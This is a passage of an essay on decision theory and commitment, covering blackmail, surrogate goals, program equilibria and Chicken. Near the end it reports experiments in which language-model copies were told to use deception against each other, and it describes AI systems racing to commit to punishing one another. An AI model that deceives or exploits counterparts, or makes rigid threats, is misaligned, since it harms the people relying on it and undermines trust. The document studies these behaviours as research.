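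DiGiovanni points out that an EDT agent who doesn't update can lose as well. Ten people close their eyes, and a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket; if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket may accept a bet that, say, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose a woman finds herself in a red jacket, cares only about her own money, and still assigns heads a probability of 1/2. She expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = $2, so she accepts. But before the toss, the expected value to her of accepting if she got a red jacket was 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25. If she had updated in proportion to the number of red jackets, she would have assigned heads a probability of 1/11 and refused.

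This is a good objection to keeping one's old probabilities while still choosing one act at a time. It doesn't affect an agent who chooses a whole policy, since she would use the −$0.25 and refuse.

His defence is less convincing for the calculator than for counterfactual mugging, where he could say that the other result of the coin toss doesn't exist. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 different statements and takes the $1,000 bet whenever it comes up. She will see "true" about 500 times, and on average she will win $495 and lose $5,000, a net loss of $4,505 from her own account. She could commit once she noticed this, so the question for a hybrid is how much that commitment would have to cover.

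### Whether a commitment can repair the default

An EDT hybrid who hasn't yet read the display can calculate that refusing the $1,000 bet will save the copies about $4.50 each. She will therefore commit to betting at no more than 99 to 1, and do as well as an updateless agent. If she waits until she has read "true", she will think refusing would cost the copies 88 cents each, and will no longer want to commit.

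Timing matters even if she makes a general commitment to stop updating. Suppose she consults two calculators that err independently, and both display "true". The correct odds are 99 × 99 to 1, or 9,801 to 1.

| When she commits | Longest odds she then accepts |
| --- | --- |
| Before either reading | 9,801 to 1 |
| Between the readings | 970,299 to 1 |
| Never | 96,059,601 to 1 |

If she commits between the readings, she starts from the 99% credence she has by then, so she still counts the first reading twice. An agent who commits after years of gathering evidence likewise counts everything she learned in those years twice.

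A commitment can also lead an agent to act on the mistake. Suppose an evidential thirder wants a charity to get as much money as possible. For $10 she can buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, and she can cheaply make copies of herself. She considers buying the ticket and, if it wins, creating 1,000 copies who remember only what she knows now. Given this plan, she weights winning by 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and losing by 0.99, so she thinks she has a 91% chance of winning. She commits to the plan because she expects the charity to get $91, but on average it will get $1. DiGiovanni finds such attempts to manage your own evidence counterintuitive, but thinks they raise no new problem for someone who already accepts what EDT recommends in similar cases without copies.

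The situations that her commitments must cover are also too common to list one by one. Skipping a $1 check on a calculation when an error would cost $1,000 is almost the same bet as Christiano's, and so is relying on one trial of a drug instead of paying for another. An EDT hybrid with enough copies that she cares about would need a commitment for every such use of evidence. She could replace them all with one rule that she treat each new piece of evidence as she would have wanted to before she had it, but that is a blanket commitment.

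A designer who wants the default to be reliable can make the hybrid reason causally, but she must then accept its exception for old scans in Newcomb's problem. If she prefers evidential reasoning and wants the agent to care about its copies, she can have it work from a fixed prior from the start. However, such an agent is already updateless, so it has little use for targeted precommitments.

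## Blackmail by a predictor: how widely to draw a commitment

Unlike anyone in the calculator example, a blackmailer cares what the agent would do, because he earns nothing by threatening someone who refuses to pay. Suppose he has learned a secret whose publication would cost the victim $1,000, and he wants $100 to keep quiet. He threatens only people he expects to pay, and he judges correctly 95% of those who would pay and 95% of those who would refuse. If someone he threatens refuses, he publishes the secret.

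Once the threat arrives, an updateful victim loses $100 if she pays and $1,000 if she refuses, so she pays, whether she reasons causally or evidentially. The blackmailer foresees this and threatens her 95% of the time, which costs her $95 on average. If she has committed to refusing, he threatens her only when he misjudges her, and she loses 0.05 × 1,000 = $50 on average. The commitment saves her $45 on average. A CDT agent has to make it before he judges her, while an EDT agent can still gain from making it until she learns whether he has threatened her.

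If the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability p, a payer loses 100p on average and a refuser loses 1,000(1 − p). Refusing is better when p exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. For a demand d and a harm L, the threshold is L / (L + d), so the smaller the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer must be for refusing to be better.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both him and a stock-trading program $150 million unless the program sends him $100 million within a day. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who starts a program that will publish material incriminating both her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can pay $1 to escape ruin, valued at $1,000,000 in the table.

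| Case | Demand | Harm | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The secret | $100 | $1,000 | 90.9% |
| The virus | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| The incriminating program | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Ruin for $1 | $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

A blackmailer who misjudges 5% of people can therefore do better by asking for less. If he asks for $50, a payer loses $47.50 on average and a refuser still loses $50. The victim's best commitment is to refuse anything above about $52.63 and pay smaller demands, so a blackmailer who knows this will ask for $52.

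Schwarz thinks refusing to pay the $1 would be insane even if the blackmailer predicts extremely well, because someone who has already received the threat can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits he can't prove this to someone who disagrees. He suggests that designers could also make an agent resist blackmail by giving it pride. If the victim would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than submit, refusing is rational even under CDT. In the case of the secret, her pride would have to be worth more than $900 to her.

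### Blackmailers who threaten everybody

Some blackmailers may threaten everyone without predicting who will pay. This can be profitable if most people pay, and one person's commitment to refuse won't stop it. If s is the share of blackmailers who do not predict, a payer loses 95(1 − s) + 100s = 95 + 5s on average, and a refuser loses 50(1 − s) + 1,000s = 50 + 950s. Refusing is better only if s is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

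| Share who threaten everybody | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $95.00 | $50.00 |
| 2% | $95.10 | $69.00 |
| 4.8% | $95.24 | $95.24 |
| 10% | $95.50 | $145.00 |
| 50% | $97.50 | $525.00 |

These figures assume that every blackmailer publishes after a refusal. Some might not, because publishing brings them no money and may expose them. If only one refusal in five leads to publication, refusing is better as long as s is below about 46%.

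The victim would do best to refuse the predictors and pay the others. With 10% of blackmailers threatening everybody, this would cost her 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = $55 on average. But if she decides to pay whenever a letter looks as though it went to thousands of people, a predictor who foresees this will send her one that does. Her exception is safe only if it depends on something he can't easily imitate, such as a police warning that thousands of people got the same letter. Pride is worse in this respect, because a proud victim refuses everybody.

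### A letter about termites

In another kind of blackmail, the predictor makes no threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then decides whether to send her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it if either the house is infested or she will pay when she gets the letter, but not both. The letter explains all this.

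*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, calls this XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". Suppose 1% of houses are infested, and compare 10,000 owners who would pay with 10,000 who would refuse:

| | Owners who pay | Owners who refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infested houses | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 9,900 | 100 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $9.9 million | $0 |
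| Average loss per owner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Both groups have the same number of infested houses. The payers also lose an average of $990 each to the predictor.

An updateful EDT agent nevertheless pays. Once she has the letter, she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays, since that would mean her house is sound, and $1,000,000 if she refuses, since that would mean it is infested. She would pay nearly $1,000,000 if the sender demanded it. In the original version, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender demands $100 million. A policy of paying loses the program $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

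The predictor need not be perfect. If he is right 95% of the time, an EDT agent who receives the letter thinks refusing would mean a 16% chance of termites and an expected loss of about $161,000. Paying would still look much better, with an expected loss of about $1,500.

A CDT agent refuses without any commitment, because paying costs her $1,000 and doesn't affect whether her house has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent also refuses, because being someone who pays would change the circumstances in which she gets the letter but wouldn't make the house less likely to be infested.

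Before she knows whether a letter has come, an EDT agent agrees with them. Committing to refuse is then no evidence of termites, and it saves her $990 on average. However, she will need a strong commitment. In the case of the secret, a deposit of just over $900, forfeited if she pays, is enough to make her refuse. With the termite letter in her hand, she thinks refusing is $999,000 worse than paying, so the deposit would have to exceed that amount. It would be easier to have somebody else open her post and throw such letters away.

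Better self-knowledge doesn't help an EDT agent either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who is sure she will pay still pays, because refusing would be terrible news. She stops only if she gives paying a probability of zero, since she then can't calculate its expected utility.

### One gap is enough for a blackmailer

A promise to refuse anyone who threatens harm doesn't cover the termite letter, because its writer threatens none. A promise never to pay for good news doesn't cover the secret. Even a promise about secrets may have gaps, since the blackmailer might ask for a vote instead of money, threaten the victim's brother, or offer her a worthless consulting contract. A promise to ignore threats may not cover the incriminating program, because it is already running when she hears of it.

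When chance determines which games an agent meets, the loss from a narrow commitment is proportional to the share of games it doesn't cover. But a blackmailer can choose the game. Suppose a victim can be blackmailed in ten equally easy ways and has committed to refusing nine of them. If the blackmailer picked one at random, she would lose 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 95 = $54.50 on average. If he knows her commitments, he uses the tenth, and she loses $95, the same as if she had made none.

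She can add the tenth to her list afterwards, but that helps little if her first payment was $100 million. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* uses a case of $100 blackmail to argue for a single blanket commitment that closes every gap, but leaves its exact scope to later research.

### Telling a threat from an offer

She could instead promise never to pay anyone who says she will be worse off if she doesn't. But a plumber might truthfully tell her that her leaking pipe will do $1,000 worth of damage unless she pays him $100 to mend it. Sending him away would cost her $900 more than paying him. Since the narrower promise saves her $45 per blackmailer, the wider one does more harm than good if it turns away more than one plumber like this for every 20 blackmailers.

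She therefore needs a way to distinguish threats from offers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threatener as someone who announces a harmful act he would otherwise have no interest in. The blackmailer fits this description, since he gains nothing from publishing except through the threat. The plumber would leave anyway if he had no prospect of payment, so he is making an offer.

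A newspaper that would earn $80 by printing the secret, and would accept $100 to drop it, is also making an offer by this test, and she should accept it. The newspaper would print the story even if it were certain she would refuse, so a reputation for refusing gains her nothing. If her promise covers newspapers, she suffers $1,000 worth of harm to save $100.

The answer can depend on when she applies the test. Suppose a reporter has to spend $50 to uncover the secret and can then earn $30 by publishing it. Once he has it, he would publish whether or not she could pay, so his request for $100 looks like an offer. But he would not have investigated without expecting somebody to pay him. If he investigates only people he expects to pay, her policy affects him just as it affects the blackmailer. She should therefore apply the test at the earliest point at which he acted on what he expected from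 her.

Whether someone expected to be paid can't be the whole test, because plumbers also learn their trade expecting people to pay. The difference is that the agent is better off when blackmailers avoid her, but worse off when plumbers do.

People can still disagree about what "worse off" means. Suppose a worker says he will strike unless he gets a raise. Striking would cost him wages, and he has no interest in it except to get the raise, so by the test of Oesterheld and colleagues he is making a threat. Many people would call it fair bargaining. The strike would leave his employer worse off than if he kept working at the old wage, but perhaps not worse off than if he had never worked there. The right comparison seems to depend on what the worker and the employer owe each other, which a calculation of expected losses can't settle.

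A hybrid might avoid these words. Let A be the chance that a demand reaches her if she is someone who would pay, and B the chance if she would refuse. She could commit to refusing whenever A × d exceeds B × L. For a demand d of $100 and a harm L of $1,000, refusing must make the demand less than a tenth as likely. The blackmailer who predicts meets this condition, since A is 0.95 and B is 0.05, but the newspaper and the sender of form letters don't. But she has to estimate A and B for somebody who may want to mislead her. A rule this general also leaves little difference between her and an agent that chooses a whole policy.

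### Deflecting threats onto something harmless

A surrogate goal is a different kind of targeted commitment, which makes threats less harmful without deterring them. The agent arranges in advance to respond to threats against something it doesn't value as it would to threats against something it does value. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published it in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls the added goal a "honeypot", meant to attract threats away from the original goals.

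Suppose publishing the secret would cost the blackmailer $30, and the victim hasn't committed to refusing. When he threatens to publish, she gives in 80% of the time, and he publishes if she refuses. She now arranges that if he threatens to burn $30 of his own money, she will respond exactly as she would to a threat to publish.

| | If she gives in (80%) | If she refuses (20%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
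| Victim, threat to publish | −$100 | −$1,000 | −$280 |
| Victim, threat to burn $30 | −$100 | $0 | −$80 |
| Blackmailer, threat to publish | +$100 | −$30 | +$74 |
| Blackmailer, threat to burn $30 | +$100 | −$30 | +$74 |

The victim gains $200 on average, and the blackmailer loses nothing by switching. If she accepts a threat to burn $29 instead, he gains 20 cents. A commitment to refuse works by making him worse off, so he has a reason to try to bind himself first. She could also pay him a fixed sum to leave her alone, but she would have to know that he expected to make $74 to choose the sum. With the surrogate goal, she doesn't need to know how often she would have given in.

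For neither side to be worse off, the burning must do her no harm and cost him no more than publishing would. She must also give in to the threat of burning as often as she would to the threat of publishing. She has to limit the arrangement to people who could really have carried out the original threat, because anyone can burn $30, including the many people who don't know her secret. And she must not start caring about burnt money in general, or she might spend her own money preventing burnings that nobody had threatened her with.

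The surrogate goal is useful only if someone would have carried out the threat, so it saves nothing for a victim who always pays. It can help a victim who has committed to refusing, because she loses money only when the blackmailer misjudges her and publishes. If he threatens to burn money instead, her average loss falls from $50 to nothing. The surrogate goal doesn't protect her from someone who sends form letters without knowing about it.

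### Improvements that are safe whatever happens

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done.

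Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider players who agree to replace a game with another of the same structure. They first remove acts that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. In one example, each remaining payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so an outcome that gives both players −9 now gives them −2. If people play games of the same structure in the same way, nobody loses by agreeing, so players can agree even if each thinks they would have won the original game. But someone might take more risks in the milder game, which would break this assumption.

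This method can't help the victim and the blackmailer if they play for themselves. When he leaves her alone, or when she pays, neither could do better without the other doing worse, so her payoffs of 0 and −100 must stay the same. Multiplying her payoffs by a constant and adding another can leave two different payoffs unchanged only if it changes none of them, so her payoff of −1,000 must stay the same too.

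The surrogate goal avoids this obstacle by changing how the decision-maker values the outcome. The decision-maker is typically someone acting for the victim, such as an AI agent instructed to treat the burnt money as a loss of $1,000, though the victim loses nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead avoid the obstacle by bringing in an outsider who buys a security whose value depends on how the game ends.

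### Making the arrangement believable

The blackmailer has good reason to doubt the arrangement, because once he threatens to burn $30, the victim has nothing real at stake and would like to refuse. If he thinks she will give in only 70% of the time, he expects $61 from threatening to burn the money and $74 from threatening to publish, so he threatens to publish. He would still do so if burning the money cost him nothing, since he would expect only $70 from that threat.

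Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could also commit to giving in less often to the original threat. If she gives in only 60% of the time, the blackmailer expects $48 from that threat and would rather threaten to burn money. But if he hasn't heard of the surrogate goal, or ignores it, he will now publish twice as often, and her average loss rises from $280 to $460.

She could show the blackmailer the code of the agent that decides for her, as the traveller in the desert might have done. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Later verification would reassure the blackmailer in advance only if she expected to suffer for breaking her word.

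Even if he believes her, she may not know what publishing would cost him. Baumann lists this kind of private information as an obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. If publishing would cost him only $10, he expects $78 from threatening it, so a surrogate that costs him $30 won't tempt him. She could lower the surrogate's cost to $10, but if publishing would really have cost him $30, she has made threatening her more profitable. Baumann (2019) adds in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* that when both sides are uncertain about each other, it is hard to attract threats to the surrogate without changing how much the threatener expects to gain.

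Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. They used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about what current models can do. Instructing a model to treat the two threats alike worked much less well than training it on examples.

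Another method that worked well used three prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original. Oesterheld and colleagues kept the last step separate partly because a model that knew the threat was harmless to its user might be less willing to give in. This method had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

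## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, commitments can make both players better off if each player's commitment depends on the other's, whereas a commitment to refuse blackmail leaves the blackmailer worse off. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent who can only choose between cooperating and defecting defects, as she would against her twin, so two such agents get 1 each.

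Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program to play for them. Each program receives the other's text and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The simplest program that can achieve cooperation compares the two texts, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to papers by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988).

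An agent's payoff depends on the two programs as follows:

| Her program | He always cooperates | He always defects | He compares texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Compare texts | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If he has submitted the comparing program, she gets 3 by submitting the same text. If she submits any other program, his program defects and she gets at most 1. The same is true for him, so neither can gain by switching alone. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) called such a set of programs a program equilibrium.

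She can submit the comparing program without knowing what he will do. If she thinks he will submit the same program with probability z and otherwise one that always defects, she expects 1 + 2z from submitting it and 1 from always defecting. She may also read his program before she submits hers. If his program compares texts, she can copy it and get 3. Unlike the agent who learns how the coin fell in counterfactual mugging, she loses nothing by using what she has learned.

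A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if a single character differs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, which has no effect on what a program does. Both programs then defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Two programmers who had never spoken would almost certainly write different texts, even if they had the same idea. The comparing program is therefore a very narrow commitment. The agent would like to commit to cooperating with any program that will cooperate with hers, however it is written.

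### Cooperating when there is a proof

A sturdier program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. This design, often called FairBot, first appeared in print in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

When two FairBots meet, each can cooperate only after proving that the other will, so they seem deadlocked. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a similar case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the programs would defect.

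Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the derivation. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever a proof of P exists, so the code alone is enough to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs cooperate when they find it.

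A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues study programs that search only up to a fixed length. The result still holds if the limit is large enough. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, the program also never gets 0, because it cooperates only when the other program will. A player who replaces her FairBot with a program that defects gets 1, because there is no proof that the new program cooperates.

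The same theorem can also produce defection, even between programs that cooperate by default. Consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, playing against its own copy. Let P be the statement that both copies defect. If there is a short enough proof of P, both copies find it and defect. By the same reasoning, P is provable, so both defect and each gets 1.

FairBot has two weaknesses. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, a variant, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The more serious weakness is that proofs may be hard to find. If a program searches every possible text in alphabetical order, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that a program could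 try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, although that works less well the more the two programs differ. If the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible. An agent that is itself a neural network could get round this by submitting a short program to play in its place.

Critch and colleagues think that companies could use the same kind of reasoning. Each would adopt internal rules that make it cooperate once it knows the other will, and let the other inspect those rules. They could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would not be a contract, and nobody would have to enforce it.

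### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. If both programs did only this, each would run the other, which would run the first again, and neither would finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this endless loop by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. He compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

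When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one run cooperates outright. Each run above it then copies the cooperation, so both programs cooperate. A chain has 1/ε runs on average.

A larger ε makes the chain shorter, but it also gives more away to a program that always defects, which gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

| ε | Average runs in a chain | Payoff to an unconditional defector |
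| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.40 |
| 33% | 3 | 2.33 |

With the payoffs in the table, ε must be no more than one third to ensure that a program can't gain by defecting. Any ε below one half keeps an unconditional defector's payoff under 3, but a program that defects only occasionally may still get more than 3. Suppose ε is 0.4 and one player submits a program that cooperates 90% of the time. The other program then cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, and the occasional defector averages about 3.01, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

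This method doesn't require analyzing the other program's code, so it also works when that program is a neural network. It is harder to extend to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the expected number of runs grows at each level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that fixes in advance how many levels of simulation remain. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it runs, so the process ends.

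A commitment of this kind is useful only if it works with commitments that other people have designed. Oesterheld's 2022 paper shows that the proof-based program cooperates with the simulating program. Both also cooperate with PrudentBot, if what PrudentBot must prove allows for the small chance that the simulating program cooperates outright. The program that compares texts defects against all of them. An agent therefore doesn't need to guess which of the more robust designs the other player will choose.

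### What conditional commitments can achieve

More generally, Tennenholtz showed that in any game with finitely many players and acts, program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible here if the players can reach them on average by choosing their acts independently, perhaps at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the amount the others couldn't stop her from getting, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

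The proof generalises the comparing program. Every player submits the same text, which lists a part for each player and a punishment for each player who submits anything else. Tennenholtz assumes that all players write in an agreed language, that the programs contain no loops and so always halt, and that each program can read the others in full.

The theorem shows that conditional commitments make cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine which efficient outcome the players will aim for. Suppose the shared text has her always cooperate and has him cooperate half the time. She averages 1.5 and he averages 4. If either submits something else, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1, so this is also an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium of the original game survives when each player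 submits a program that plays their part in it, so two programs that always defect are an equilibrium too.

The commitments needn't be programs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. A tough lawyer always fights, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Both spouses should hire flexible lawyers, since hiring a tough one would make the other side fight.

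Each lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type rather than to the other's final act. Kalai and colleagues require this because commitments that depend on the other side's act can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

Their own folk theorem applies to finite games between two players who know each other's payoffs. Each player can still decline to commit and play the original game. Conditional commitments can achieve any individually rational payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating, including by a joint lottery. In the lottery, each player's commitment includes a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. If one player chooses her number at random, the other can't influence the result.

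Randomizing jointly helps when the players want to take turns. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. If both enter, each gets 1. If only one enters, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither enters, both get nothing. If the firms choose independently and earn equal amounts, they do best by each entering with probability 5/9, which gives each about 2.78 on average. If they use a fair joint lottery to pick which one enters, each gets 5 on average. A joint lottery wouldn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because taking turns at defecting alone averages only 2.5 each, less than mutual cooperation.

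Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players need a lot of coordination, because both commitments must name the same plan. They leave open what happens with more players, private information, or commitments that others can only partly observe. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the approach to private information.

### Whether a causal reasoner can use such programs

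DiGiovanni thinks that a CDT agent can cooperate in this way without giving up causal decision theory. If she can submit a program, the other player's program will read it, so her choice of program causally affects what his program does. If she expects him to submit the comparing program, she submits it too, because doing so causes his program to cooperate.

She doesn't need to be updateless either, because she can use everything she knows when she chooses the program. The program is a policy for only one game.

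Critch and colleagues, on the other hand, describe contemporary game theory as "ill-equipped" to study programs that can read each other, because even a single game between two known programs can have such a surprising result. In a 2016 sentence that DiGiovanni quotes, Critch similarly said that CDT isn't an adequate framework for describing competition between algorithms that reason about each other's source code.

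Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate predicting what the programs will do from choosing which one to submit. Suppose a designer wrongly believes that two copies of the program that gives the benefit of the doubt will cooperate, and that two FairBots will defect. If she expects the other player to submit whichever design she does, she picks the first and gets 1. She followed CDT by picking the program she expected to have the best effects, but she was wrong about the effects. A designer who followed FDT and had the same false beliefs would have made the same mistake. Either designer could have used Löb's theorem to predict correctly what the programs would do.

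Critch and colleagues are right that this matters for the folk theorems. If designers can't foresee what their programs will do, it makes little sense to assume that each has chosen the best reply to the other's program. But that is an objection to assuming equilibrium, and it applies whatever decision theory the designers follow.

CDT and FDT still differ when an agent can't submit a program. Suppose a FairBot has already read the code of an agent who must now cooperate or defect. DiGiovanni suggests that Critch, read charitably, may mean only that a CDT agent won't consider how her decision logically determines her own algorithm. An agent who reasons this way defects, FairBot finds no proof that she will cooperate, and both get 1. An FDT agent could treat FairBot's output as depending on her own decision procedure and cooperate. Both would then get 3, if FairBot could prove in time that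 she would cooperate. The causal hybrid has the same problem here as it has in Newcomb's problem when the scan is old.

She also has to give up control once she has submitted her program, like the traveller who has given her bank irrevocable instructions. When a FairBot has proved that the other program will cooperate, it could get 5 by defecting, and a CDT agent choosing at that moment would defect. If she kept the power to overrule her program, the other program could no longer prove that hers would cooperate.

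If a hybrid gets to submit a program in a fraction *a* of these games, and always meets a program that will cooperate with it, it averages 1 + 2*a*. It needs to know the rules in time to submit a program, but it doesn't have to commit before the other player does.

### Programs written by language models

These results assume that somebody can write suitable programs and understand other people's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models on both tasks. They first showed the models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time when they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes on programs that act partly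 at random.

This task is easier than one where the other program also reads the agent's code. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't react to anything, so the model never has to work out what two programs will conclude about each other.

In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as here. Each copy then saw the opposing program and the results, and wrote a new program. Each of the ten runs continued for ten rewrites. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

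The main results are average payoffs, not rates of cooperation. All three types generally did best against the cooperative models, which the other two types exploited to some extent. But the deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could end up stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

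It isn't clear how much of the cooperation depended on reading code. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round of submissions and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models moved towards simple versions of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves, and a program that plays only once has no earlier moves to respond to. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to settle on cooperation.

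Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment doesn't distinguish a hybrid from an agent that selects a whole policy from its prior, because every model could submit a program before every game, and both agents would then have reason to submit the same one. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to let another player's program read an agent's code before the agent had heard of the game.

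## Chicken: when both sides want to commit first

An agent can safely read the other player's program before submitting her own in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken she can lose most of what she hoped to win by waiting to see what the other player does. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on, which game theorists call daring. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they crash and each gets 0.

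Suppose the agent must choose without knowing what the other driver will do, and thinks he will swerve with probability x. She expects 4x from daring and 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x from swerving, so she dares if x is above 0.5. If x is 0.6, she expects 2.4 from daring and 2.2 from swerving, so she dares. If he thinks the same about her, he dares too, and both get 0.

DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining problems like Chicken from problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players want the same cooperative outcome and only need a way to rely on each other. In Chicken, a pair of conditional commitments could bind both drivers to swerve, but each would prefer that only the other swerve.

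### Throwing away the steering wheel

The best-known way to win is for one driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. He then gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves and she gets 4. But he could have thrown his own wheel out a moment earlier. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this contest among agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. He argues that whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

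An agent who commits early does so with less information. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have got.

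The two principles can give quite different answers. Suppose the systems must divide 100 units of energy, and one of them can use no more than 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 33.3 to the one with limited needs and 66.7 to the other. If each system uses the principle that favours it, together they claim 116.7 units, so each classifies the other as a bully and they fight when they meet years later.

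An agent who commits late has to respond to the other side's demand. If the other driver has already thrown away his steering wheel, the best she can get is a payoff of 1.

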